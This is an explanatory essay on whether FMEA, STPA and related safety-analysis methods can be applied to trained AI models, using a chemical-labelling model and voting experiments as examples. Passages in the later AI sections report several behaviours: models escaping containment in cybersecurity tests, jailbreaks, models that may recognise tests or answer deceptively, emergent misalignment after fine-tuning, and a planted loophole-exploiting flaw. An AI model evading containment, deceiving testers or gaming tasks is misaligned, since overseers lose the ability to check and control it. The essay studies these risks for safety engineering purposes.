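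On this view, engineers should treat safety as a problem of control. They should decide what the system must never do, then make sure that the software, operators and managers controlling it prevent that. Control can fail because a part breaks, but also because a requirement is missing, a command comes at the wrong moment, or a controller acts on false information about the situation. Mars Polar Lander's software had such false information, because it recorded a landing that had not happened.

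### STPA on an electric bicycle

Leveson turned this theory into a four-step method called *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA). An electric bicycle can illustrate the steps. A sensor measures how hard the rider presses the pedals, and a small computer, the controller, sets how much power the motor adds.

The engineers first define the loss they want to prevent, which is an injury to the rider or someone else. One hazard that could lead to it is the bicycle accelerating when the rider doesn't want it to. The engineers therefore need to enforce the rule that the motor may run only when the rider wants help.

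The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The rider controls the bicycle with the pedals and brake levers. The controller receives signals from the pedal sensor and a switch on the brakes, and commands the motor. The rider learns what the motor is doing mostly by feel. The diagram shows commands and feedback, whereas an FMEA would usually start from a list of parts.

**Find the unsafe commands.** The analyst takes each command and asks how it could be dangerous in four ways:

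| How the command can be unsafe | "Run the motor" |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The motor gives no help on a steep hill, and the rider wobbles into traffic |
| Given when it is dangerous | The motor runs while the rider is waiting at a junction |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Help arrives a second late, when the rider has begun a sharp turn |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The motor keeps running after the rider stops pedalling |

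**The analyst explains how each could happen.** For the second row, the analyst asks why the controller would run the motor at a junction. The pedal sensor could be broken, which an FMEA would also find. Or the rider could be resting a foot on the pedal while waiting for the light to change. The sensor correctly measures the pressure, the controller correctly responds by running the motor, and the bicycle lurches into the junction.

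The designer could require the pedals to be turning as well as under pressure before the motor starts. That would solve the problem at the junction but delay the motor's help on a hill start, and the first row of the table lists that delay as a danger. The analyst has to check the new rule against the whole table, much as an FMEA analyst has to repeat the analysis after a design change.

### FMEA and STPA on the same car

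*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) tests whether STPA finds more than FMEA by applying both to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already done the STPA for an earlier study. A second, with 20 years of industry experience, did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the first one's results. The two analyses took about the same time.

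The STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 were common to both, 9 came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA. But their detailed list matches 11 STPA hazards to 13 FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA entries each. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found, not 9, and the percentages elsewhere in the study also fit 11.

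The hazards that only FMEA found were significant. Two of them were failures to switch between automatic and manual braking. The FMEA analyst gave each a risk priority number of 80 out of a possible 125, a score that only one other entry reached. Only FMEAlisted a slow operating system and an attacker who imitates one of the sensors.

Three of the hazards that only STPA found involved unneeded braking. An FMEA analyst using the Department of Defense's 1980 checklist would probably have found unneeded braking too, because the first entry was "premature operation". These three hazards therefore don't clearly show an advantage for STPA's questions about unsafe commands.

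Some of the differences may come from how the study matched hazards between the two methods. Sulaman and colleagues list "incorrect input from object detection system" as found only by STPA, and "erroneous radar and camera" as found only by FMEA, but these seem to be much the same hazard.

STPA's clearest advantage was in explaining causes. Its analyst listed delayed, missing and corrupted messages as causes of many hazards, while the FMEA analyst often recorded little more than a software defect. FMEA had the advantage of ranking its results, which STPA doesn't do. Neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system.

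Each method had only one analyst, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Two hospital teams that both used FMEA had only about a third of their failure modes in common, while the two analysts here used different methods and had half or more in common. This is some evidence against the idea that the choice of method decides what people find.

Other comparisons favour STPA more strongly. According to Sulaman and colleagues, Ishimatsu and colleagues applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and reported that it found every cause in the existing fault trees and FMEA, as well as others. Fleming and colleagues studied a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans and identified 19 safety requirements missing from the official analyses. But Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA's developers had carried out or taken part in the earlier comparisons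 with methods like FMEA. An analyst who starts with the official results and looks for additions also has an advantage over the people who produced them.

### How much the older methods can find

Engineers who defend the older methods can reply that nobody competent uses a hardware FMEA alone. A functional FMEA of the lander would include the function "shut down the engines", and one obvious failure mode is shutting them down too early. On Ariane 5, a common mode analysis would have shown that both inertial units ran the same program. Under the FAA's approach to independence, engineers would then have had to count a software error in both units as a single failure. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board similarly recommended that the programme reconsider which components were critical and include single points of failure in software.

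The reply is stronger for the rocket than for the lander. Before the landing, more than 50 senior experts at JPL drew up a fault tree of what could go wrong during the descent, including a premature touchdown signal. They asked Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, how the software handled such a signal. The company's description of the design and testing satisfied them, but the software did not behave as intended.

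Using STPA, the experts might still have listed "engines shut down before touchdown" and reached the same reassuring answer. Finding the error required following a brief signal through the program, one reading at a time. STPA's fourth step encourages this because analysts must consider how a controller could come to act on false information, but an analyst who accepts a summary of the software can still miss the error. Boeing's engineers had likewise listed unwanted movement of the 737 MAX's stabiliser and then misjudged how pilots would respond.

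Whether STPA is better than functional methods is not settled. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which also starts from what a system does, and concluded that STPA was better for several interacting systems with a lot of software. This comparison is more relevant than one with a hardware FMEA, but it concerns how well analysts generate requirements, not how many accidents they prevent.

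### Software without a failure rate

Engineers cannot give a programming error a failure rate as they would a valve, whichever method they use to find it, because the error takes effect only when the software receives particular inputs. The inertial software never failed this way on Ariane 4 but would have stopped on every Ariane 5 flight with that trajectory, so a failure rate measured on one rocket would have been useless for the other.

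The Department of Defense avoided the problem in 1980 by excluding software from its FMECA standard. Aviation regulators couldn't do that, because software flies the aircraft. They accept development assurance instead, usually under DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. The worse the failure condition that the software could contribute to, the more objectives its developers have to meet:

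| Worst failure condition | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 |
| Major | C | 62 |
| Minor | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and record-keeping. At Level A, someone other than the developer must check the work for 30 of these objectives. Developers must also be able to trace each requirement to the code and its tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

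Level A has an especially demanding rule for testing decisions in the code. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Mars Polar Lander's program, which was not subject to DO-178C, shut down the engines if three conditions were true: the stored value indicated touchdown, the sensor was good, and the lander had reached 40 metres. Four tests would satisfy the rule here, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false in each.

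The lander's code would have passed all four, because the decision itself was correct. The error was a missing line elsewhere, and test coverage measures only code that has been written. Tracing the requirements would have been more useful, because a reviewer comparing the two documents would have had a good chance of noticing that the sentence about ignoring early sensor data had been left out.

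Development assurance is weaker when the original requirement is wrong. DO-178C directs reviewers to check for numbers that grow too large for the software to store, as happened on Ariane 5. The Ariane engineers did check, but their analysis left out the new trajectory, and they judged the horizontal speed to be safe. The standard also gives no probability of software failure, and states that meeting a software level does not imply any such probability. A manufacturer therefore enters the calculated failure rates of its hardware in a fault tree and relies on a separate argument for the software.

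### Why testing cannot supply the rate

It would be simpler to test the software until it had demonstrated the required reliability. For a catastrophic failure condition, that means about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Suppose the program's true failure rate is exactly that, and that the test inputs match real flights. The chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than 10⁻⁹, engineers need a test so long that a program at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

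e^(−10⁻⁹ × t) = 0.05

t = ln 20 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years on 1,000 computers. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers corrected the error, they would have a new program and would have to restart the test.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that an engineer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some period without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, so a year without failure is weak evidence that the program will run without failure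 for the next century.

Testing can support more modest claims. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which ten computers could complete in four months. Combining two such programs, written by separate teams, would give a rate of 10⁻⁸ only if their failures were independent. John Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, which students had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because different teams find the same parts of a problem difficult.

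A faster simulation can shorten the test, but it tests only the situations that somebody has put into it. Ariane 5's engineers ran many simulations with the expected trajectory, but none exposed the error, because none included the real inertial software.

### Hazards without a fault in cars

In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard for dangerous behaviour by a system that has not failed. The standard's term for this subject is *safety of the intended functionality*.

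Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a steel bridge over a motorway. The road dips just before the bridge, so the radar beam hits the steel and produces a strong reflection from straight ahead. The software treats the reflection as an obstacle, and the car brakes hard with a lorry behind it. Every part has worked, so an engineer who lists only faults would miss this hazard.

ISO 21448 calls the dip and the bridge a *triggering condition*, a feature of the situation that sets off the dangerous behaviour. It calls the weakness they expose a *functional insufficiency*. The weakness can be in the specification, if nobody considered bridges after a dip, or in the equipment's performance, if the radar cannot measure height well enough to tell a bridge from a lorry. The standard also covers misuse that a carmaker could reasonably foresee, such as relying on a driver-assistance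 system to drive the car by itself.

The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Once the engineers know about the bridge, they can change the design, for example by requiring the camera to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes hard. They then have to test the new design at real and simulated bridges and check that the car still brakes for a stationary lorry, which a camera might miss in fog.

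Hazardous situations that are still unknown are harder to deal with. Engineers search for them by driving on many kinds of road, varying conditions in simulations and studying accident reports. The carmaker also sets a limit on the risk it will accept and works out how much testing would show that the car stays within that limit. After sales begin, the carmaker has to keep watching for situations it missed.

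The arithmetic of software testing also applies here. If a carmaker accepts one crash from unneeded braking per 100 million kilometres, it needs about 300 million kilometres without such a crash to be 95% confident that its cars meet that limit. A fleet of 1,000 test cars, each covering 300 kilometres a day, would take almost three years to drive that far, and a major software update could make the results obsolete.

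The carmaker can reduce the distance required by counting unneeded braking instead of the crashes it causes, which are rarer. If one unneeded braking event in 1,000 leads to a crash, the limit is one event per 100,000 kilometres, and 300,000 kilometres without any would be enough. The fleet could cover that in a day, but a single day would include very little of the weather and traffic that the cars will meet. The calculation also depends heavily on the figure of one in 1,000, which corresponds to β in the military's formula and can be just as uncertain.

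## Which assumptions hold for a trained model

Investigators could trace the loss of Ariane 5 to a single data conversion because programmers had written it as a line of code. When a trained model makes a mistake, its developers usually have no faulty line to find, because the mistake doesn't come from any single one of the model's billions of numbers.

### The argument from understanding

This suggests a strong argument against using FMEA on trained models. Engineers can make a system safe only if they understand it, and nobody understands how trained models work, so engineers cannot make them safe.

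People who build the models accept much of this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Dario Amodei, co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, calls developers' lack of understanding of their models "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". When a model summarises a financial document, he writes, its developers cannot explain precisely why it chose one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake. They choose its structure, data and training algorithm, but the mechanisms inside it form during training. He concludes that developers cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and wants researchers to develop better tools for looking inside models.

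*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines five older industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and finds that each combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. The ban on catastrophic single failures in aircraft is one such guarantee. The paper argues that developers cannot yet give such guarantees for advanced AI because they have no blueprint of a model's internal logic. It still recommends adapting FMEA and similar techniques to advanced AI.

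"Understanding" is too vague to test, but FMEA relies on seven more specific assumptions:

| Assumption | What the analyst needs it for |
|---|---|
| Engineers can specify correct behaviour | Deciding what counts as a failure |
| The system divides into parts with separate roles | Filling in rows and tracing effects upwards |
| Engineers can list the failure modes in advance | Trusting that no dangerous row is missing |
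| A failure rate from tests applies in use | Ranking failures and checking limits |
| Backups fail independently | Multiplying probabilities |
| Detection does not depend on the failed part | Counting alarms and inspections as protection |
| A local fix stays local | Limiting how much to reanalyse after a change |

A system that labels chemicals is a convenient test case. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a program that looks up a substance on the European Chemicals Agency's website. A language model then reads images of the page and returns the official hazard statements, such as "highly flammable liquid and vapour". If a factory printed its labels this way and the model left out that statement for acetone, a worker might store the drum beside a heater.

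### Specifying correct behaviour

The specification for the labels is that the model's list of hazards must match the agency's. Tunctürk and colleagues scored the answers this way, so an analyst could tell which answers failed.

Even this specification has a gap, because the researchers told the models to use only the page but could not enforce it. The classifications are public, so a model may have memorised some of them during training. A model that reproduces acetone's hazards from memory passes the test, but may print an outdated label after the agency changes its list.

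A general-purpose chatbot has no official list to match. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the lack of an agreed definition of failure as its first challenge. The paper would count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and a model declining to answer because it lacks evidence as a success. A customer who sees only the answers might well judge both cases the other way round.

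Ordinary software has this problem too. Mars Polar Lander's program met its written requirements. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding tools write many versions of a missile-defence program from a single specification. Some versions failed because the specification did not make clear which of two methods to use for comparing angles. The methods agree in exact arithmetic, but the program compared numbers with a rounding tolerance, so the methods gave different answers very close to the limit.

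The assumption therefore survives for a narrow task with an outside standard of correctness, and weakens as the task becomes broader.

### Parts with separate roles

The oil pump in a compressor only moves oil, so an analyst can give it its own rows. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside trained models, have looked for parts that also have a single function. They began with neurons, the units that each compute one number. Some neurons in image models responded to one recognisable thing, such as a wheel. In language models, according to Amodei, the vast majority responded to many unrelated words and concepts.

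Researchers made progress by looking for combinations of neurons, called *features*, that each correspond to a single concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the researchers had probably found at most 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

Researchers have also traced some *circuits*, in which one feature triggers another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin. An analyst could write a worksheet row for a step like this. But by April 2025 researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

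These partial maps already have some use. In one Anthropic exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging for diagnosis, but these teams knew that a flaw had been planted, which made their task easier than that of an FMEA analyst, who has to find flaws that nobody has noticed.

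For now, the assumption fails inside the model. Similarly, development assurance fails there because nobody can trace each of the model's numbers back to a requirement. The assumption still holds outside the model. The labelling program has separate parts for finding the web page, capturing it, reading it and returning the result, and an analyst can treat the model as one block among them.

Engineers already do this with people. Aircraft manufacturers treat the pilot as a whole, rather than dividing the brain into components, and test what pilots do when a warning light comes on. Ordinary software is much easier to divide, because programmers write it in sections with names and stated purposes.

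### Listing the failure modes

An analyst can list ways for the labelling model to fail without knowing anything about its neurons:

| Failure mode | Effect | How the factory finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Returns no hazard statements | Blank label | The label is visibly blank |
| Omits one statement | A worker may treat a flammable liquid as safe | No sign |
| Adds a statement that does not apply | Unnecessary precautions | A worker may question it |
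| Returns another chemical's statements | The wrong precautions | No sign, unless the worker knows the chemical |

Two of these rows match what happened in the experiment. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash returned no statements whenever it failed, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B omitted one statement each time it failed. Qwen's failures are more dangerous for the factory because a label missing one statement still looks complete.

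The list is manageable because the model can only choose from a fixed set of statements. For models that can use other software, the possible outputs include almost anything a person could do at a computer. Pan and colleagues offer an FMEA table for AI with 12 broad failure modes, one of which is "unsafe actions". That category is wide enough to cover these outputs, but an analyst needs to know which action could be unsafe, and in what circumstances, before designing a protection against it. Pan and colleagues also cite cybersecurity tests in which models with access to other software got past their containment and affected real systems.

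People can also deliberately search for *jailbreaks*, prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. Amodei says there are a huge number of these, and that developers can discover one only by trying it. When a valve sticks because of corrosion, the failure doesn't come from someone searching for a way to cause it.

The assumption was never fully true for older systems either: the two English hospital teams each missed most of what the other found. An analyst can probably do about as well for a model with a narrow range of outputs as for ordinary equipment, but the assumption fails for a model that can act freely.

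### Failure rates in tests and in use

Tunctürk and colleagues gave each of three models the same nine substances ten times. Qwen, the smallest model, made no errors in 20 attempts on substances with a single hazard statement. On substances with two or more, it failed 30 times out of 70, or 43%. Its overall failure rate therefore depends on what the factory stores:

| Share of chemicals with two or more hazard statements | Qwen's expected failure rate |
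|---|---|
| 80% | 34% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 20% | 9% |

The model is identical in all three rows. A factory that knows its own mix can correct for the difference by weighting the test results, but only for differences that the testers measured. If the agency redesigns its web pages, nobody will have a failure rate for the new layout. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the inputs in use a *distribution shift*.

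Repeating a test can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Qwen had ten attempts at each of the seven substances with several hazards. It failed 30 times, all on the same three substances, so it must have failed every attempt at those three. The 70 attempts therefore give little more information than seven would have. A standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 31% to 55% for 30 failures in 70 independent attempts, and from about 10% to 82% for three in seven.

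Engineers can't make a model fail sooner by heating it, as they can with electronic components. Pan and colleagues describe stressing the system instead with corrupted data, hostile inputs or failing tools. This is a good way to find failure modes, but AI engineers have no equivalent of the Arrhenius relation, which converts failure rates at high temperatures into rates at normal ones. They therefore can't use failures on hostile inputs to calculate a failure rate for ordinary inputs.

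Trends in field records can be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving cars on Californian roads left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The variance of the monthly totals was about twice what a smoothly changing rate per mile would produce for Waymo, and about three times for Pony AI. For Cruise and Zoox it was close to the expected level. Once the analysis allowed for the extra variation, Waymo's apparent improvement was no longer distinguishable from no change.

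A measured rate can also go out of date quickly. Pan and colleagues advise engineers to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes. A factory that uses a model over the internet may not know when the supplier updates it. Two of the three models in the labelling study were used over the internet, without a fixed version.

The assumption holds less well for trained models, but it already held poorly for military electronics and Ariane's inertial software. Testing for very rare failures would take too long for a trained model, as it would for ordinary software.

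### Copies and rival models

Aircraft engineers multiply the probabilities of two failures only after showing that the failures are independent. A developer who has one language model check another, or has several vote, might hope to multiply their failure probabilities in the same way.

Two copies of one model come nowhere near independence. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one model passed its work to a second. When both were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Suppose that each copy fails on 10% of tasks. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. With a 90% overlap, the share x on which both fail satisfies

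x / (0.1 + 0.1 − x) = 0.9

so x is about 9.5%. The second copy would then provide almost no protection.

Some of the overlap could come from the handover, since a bad result from one model can spoil the other's work. But the overlap fell when the researchers replaced one copy with a different model, so sharing a model explains at least part of it. Using a different model from another company did not reduce the overlap further. This is a preprint by independent researchers, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported that the one about companies failed.

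Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even across companies.

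A third is a rather low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students sitting the same exam would probably also agree more than a third of the time. A mistake in the answer key would also increase agreement. But whatever the reason for the agreement, if two of three models choose the same wrong answer, they outvote the one that is right.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best model alone.

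Programs written by language models show the same pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 12 models to solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was only 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent failures would have raised the share to roughly 95%. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent failures.

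Ron and colleagues had the coding tools write the same missile-defence program that Knight and Leveson had given to students in 1986. Forty-eight versions passed an initial check, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. The program had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many versions made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through all three, which is far larger when the points are almost in a line.

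Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which accounted for 56% of all the failures. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two versions that had never failed on their own, which guaranteed a correct majority. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the versions in a group share.

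The four voting experiments seem to disagree until one looks at what each compares the vote with:

| Experiment | Single model or program | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 90.5% correct (best) | 84.3% correct |
| Tunctürk and colleagues, several hazards | 0 failures in 70 (best) | 1 failure in 70 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 88% solved (average) | 91% solved |
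| Ron and colleagues | 387 failures per million (average) | 131 failures per million |

The vote beats the average model but not the best one, so an engineer who knows which model is best should probably use that model alone. Otherwise, a vote is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of choosing a bad one.

The program that counts the votes can also fail, and it is a single point of failure. If the models lose the vote with probability Φ and the counting program fails with probability v, the whole system fails with probability

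v + (1 − v) × Φ

At the optimistic end of Tunctürk and colleagues' estimates, Φ is about 3.5%. If v is 5%, the system fails 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.035 = 8.3% of the time. The middle model alone, also at the optimistic end, fails 8.2% of the time, so the vote no longer improves on that model.

The assumption that failures are independent therefore does not hold for copies of a model, and holds only weakly for different models. It had already failed for the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students and for Ariane's two inertial units. The new difficulty is that companies can easily run thousands of copies of one model, which are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas thousands of human workers would make different ones.

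### Detecting a failure

A pressure gauge can reveal a pump's failure because it doesn't share the pump's parts. Developers often check one language model's answers with another, called a *judge*, but the two can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by treating a judge's own answers as the correct ones. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, because they approved wrong answers that matched their own. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, so a judge that is wrong about a question would approve another model's wrong answer about that often.

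The assumption is even weaker if the fault could affect how the model behaves during a test. Researchers have reported that some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Amodei points out that testers who look for deceit by talking to a model are relying on answers that may themselves be deceitful. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may yield some information but is obviously unreliable.

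Tests of ordinary machines have also given misleading results. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers had written the software to cheat, so investigators could look for the code that did it. If a trained model behaved differently in tests, there might be no such code to find, and its developers might not have intended the difference.

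Detection still works when the check is separate from the model. A person at the factory could compare a sample of labels with the agency's pages and would find the statements Qwen omitted, whatever the cause. Engineers can also build separate monitors that check a model's outputs during use.

### Repairing one fault

If the designer of a compressor adds a lever to the relief valve, the oil pump keeps working, so the analyst has to reconsider only the valve and whatever it affects. Developers often correct a trained model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts numbers that the model also uses for other tasks.

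Betley and colleagues found that the side effects can be broad. When they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, some of the models also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* that the results included malicious recommendations and deceptive behaviour. He noted that the broad effect appeared only in some cases.

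Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied the same effect and found it broad but uneven: some test questions brought out much more bad behaviour than others. They varied the training schedule for one narrow task, but did not find a version that learned the task equally well with less harm elsewhere. They also compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training examples and on unrelated test questions were moderately to highly similar, which suggests that training altered something the models use for both.

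They also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If that holds more widely, developers might learn where to look for side effects before they make a change.

These experiments show that a developer cannot assume a small correction has only a small effect. They used harmful training examples, so they do not show that teaching a model to read acetone's page correctly would make it malicious. But after fine-tuning the labelling model on acetone, the factory would still have to retest it on every kind of chemical.

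The assumption that one part can be changed without affecting the others fails for changes to the model's weights but holds for changes outside the model. For example, a programmer can add a rule that rejects blank labels without affecting how the model reads a page. Ordinary software falls in between, because a small change can break a distant part of a program, but a programmer can usually search for the other places that use the changed code.

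### Working without an explanation

A defender of FMEA can reply that functional FMEA never needed an account of the mechanism. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) begins its summary of the method with a list of functions. The rows for the labelling model also start from its function, and none refers to neurons.

The reply works until the next step, where the analyst must record the cause of each failure and estimate how often it will occur. For "omits one statement", the analyst may have to write "unknown" as the cause and a very uncertain number as the frequency. The row still justifies adding a check on the labels, but it doesn't help the developer decide what to change inside the model. For a pump, a cause such as "worn gears" would show the engineer what to fix. The analyst also needs a list of functions first, which is hard to write for a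 chatbot that people use for many different tasks.

Another reply is that engineering has often come before theory. Steam engines were in use for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Amodei accepts that people sometimes control things they understand only in principle, and gives economies and the development of the human brain as examples of such partial understanding. The military's handbook of failure rates also had only a limited basis in physics.

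Builders without a theory needed long experience with designs that changed slowly, and iron behaved the same way from year to year. Developers can replace a language model within months, and much of the evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. A mistake can also affect more people, since a bad update to a popular model can reach all its users within days, whereas a badly made boiler endangered the people around it. Experience is therefore a good substitute for theory when a model stays fixed and does one job for years, but a poor one when each new general-purpose model is released.

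The most practical response is to treat the model as an untrusted part. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an AI agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its permissions like an untrusted program's. A separate mechanism that the agent cannot switch off or alter should check each action before it takes effect. The safety argument then depends mainly on that mechanism, which engineers can write and analyse with ordinary methods. Aircraft engineers do something similar when they assume that any failure of a control box could command a thrust reverser to open.

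For the labels, the printing program could reject blank lists and any statement that is not on the agency's official list. That would stop all of Gemini's failures and none of Qwen's, because a list with one statement missing would pass both checks. To catch Qwen's failures, the factory would need the correct answers from another source, and if it had a reliable database of them, it would not need the model.

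The factory could instead make the worst valid label harmless, for example by storing every new chemical as if it were flammable until a person has checked the page. This protection is effective regardless of how the model works. It requires some storage space and a few minutes of someone's time for each chemical.

The same approach becomes less practical as the model's work gets harder to check. If a model writes a long computer program, a reviewer may need days to make sure it is safe, and a simple rule that blocked every dangerous program would also block many useful ones. A company that wants the model's full speed has to let some outputs through unchecked, and for those it relies on the model again.

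## FMEA for machine learning inside vehicles and other products

A self-driving car makes decisions many times a second, so nobody can check each one before the car acts on it. Engineers who build trained models into cars or medical equipment therefore have to look for dangerous mistakes in advance, and several groups have adapted FMEA to help them. Their versions differ mainly in whether a row of the worksheet describes a step in building the model, a group of people the model affects, or a step in the work the model supports.

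*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the carmakers' standard for electronics, gives a reason not to adapt the method at all. It accepts that some faults, such as a bad training set, occur only in machine learning. But it argues that the resulting failures are not new, because a trained model fails as most software does, by giving the wrong output for some input, and it concludes that the standard's existing advice on failure analysis still applies. This is a fair point about the failure modes, but the analyst also has to list their causes, and the most detailed adaptation concentrates on those.

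### Pipelines, people and patients

The *ML FMEA* treats the building of a model like a production line. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into 11 steps, from requesting data to studying how the finished model performs in use, and applies a process FMEA to each. Most of the team work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries.

They describe 37 potential failures and pair almost every one with a remedy. For example, if a request for data goes out late, the team may collect its images in the wrong season, so the request should state the season. If the team validates the model on data derived from its training set, the model will look more reliable than it is, so the team should collect an independent set. The severity, occurrence and detection columns are the same as in an ordinary process FMEA. The failure modes, causes and remedies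 are already filled in, so a team starts with a checklist instead of a blank table.

Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning experts already know most of these remedies. They say that developers usually apply them after a model performs badly, whereas the worksheet prompts them to do so beforehand. Some of the remedies don't suit the failures they are paired with. The remedy for delays in importing data is to check the data for accuracy and completeness, which doesn't reduce the delay. The remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm is to tune its settings, which may leave the wrong algorithm in use.

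The original version also had two gaps, which *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) addressed. It added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. Without this the team has little basis for scoring severity, because a detector that misses a pedestrian does no harm in a photo album but could kill someone if it is used in a lorry. The paper also added a step for creating the correct answers from which the model learns, and new scoring criteria because the usual ones had proved ambiguous for this kind of work.

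In *FMEA-AI*, Li and Chignell (2022) use FMEA to look for unfairness. They identify which groups of users suffer most when a particular component fails. They define fairness as satisfying people's claims in proportion and use this definition when estimating how likely and how severe a failure is.

Everyone crossing a road has an equal claim to be seen by an approaching car. Suppose that a detector misses one adult in 1,000 but one child in 100, and that a tenth of pedestrians are children. It then misses

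0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.19%

of pedestrians overall. An analyst with a single row for "misses a pedestrian" would enter 0.19%, about a fifth of the true rate for children. Separate rows would reveal the difference, but only if the analyst thought of children as a group and had enough images of them to measure the rate.

In medicine, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, treat the whole model as one step in a patient's care. In their example, a hospital scans a patient, a model marks possible tumours, and physicians interpret the results and choose a treatment. The method comes from radiotherapy, where hospitals already run machines with a vast number of parts that can fail. Mercolli and colleagues give three causes for a wrong output from the model, with scores that they describe as purely illustrative:

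| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The last row assumes the worst case, in which the model is unreliable and nobody notices its mistakes. Mercolli and colleagues then draw a fault tree, in which a wrong output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also miss the error. If the hospital has physicians examine every scan themselves, the detection score might fall from 10 to 2 and the RPN from 240 to 48, even though the model is no better.

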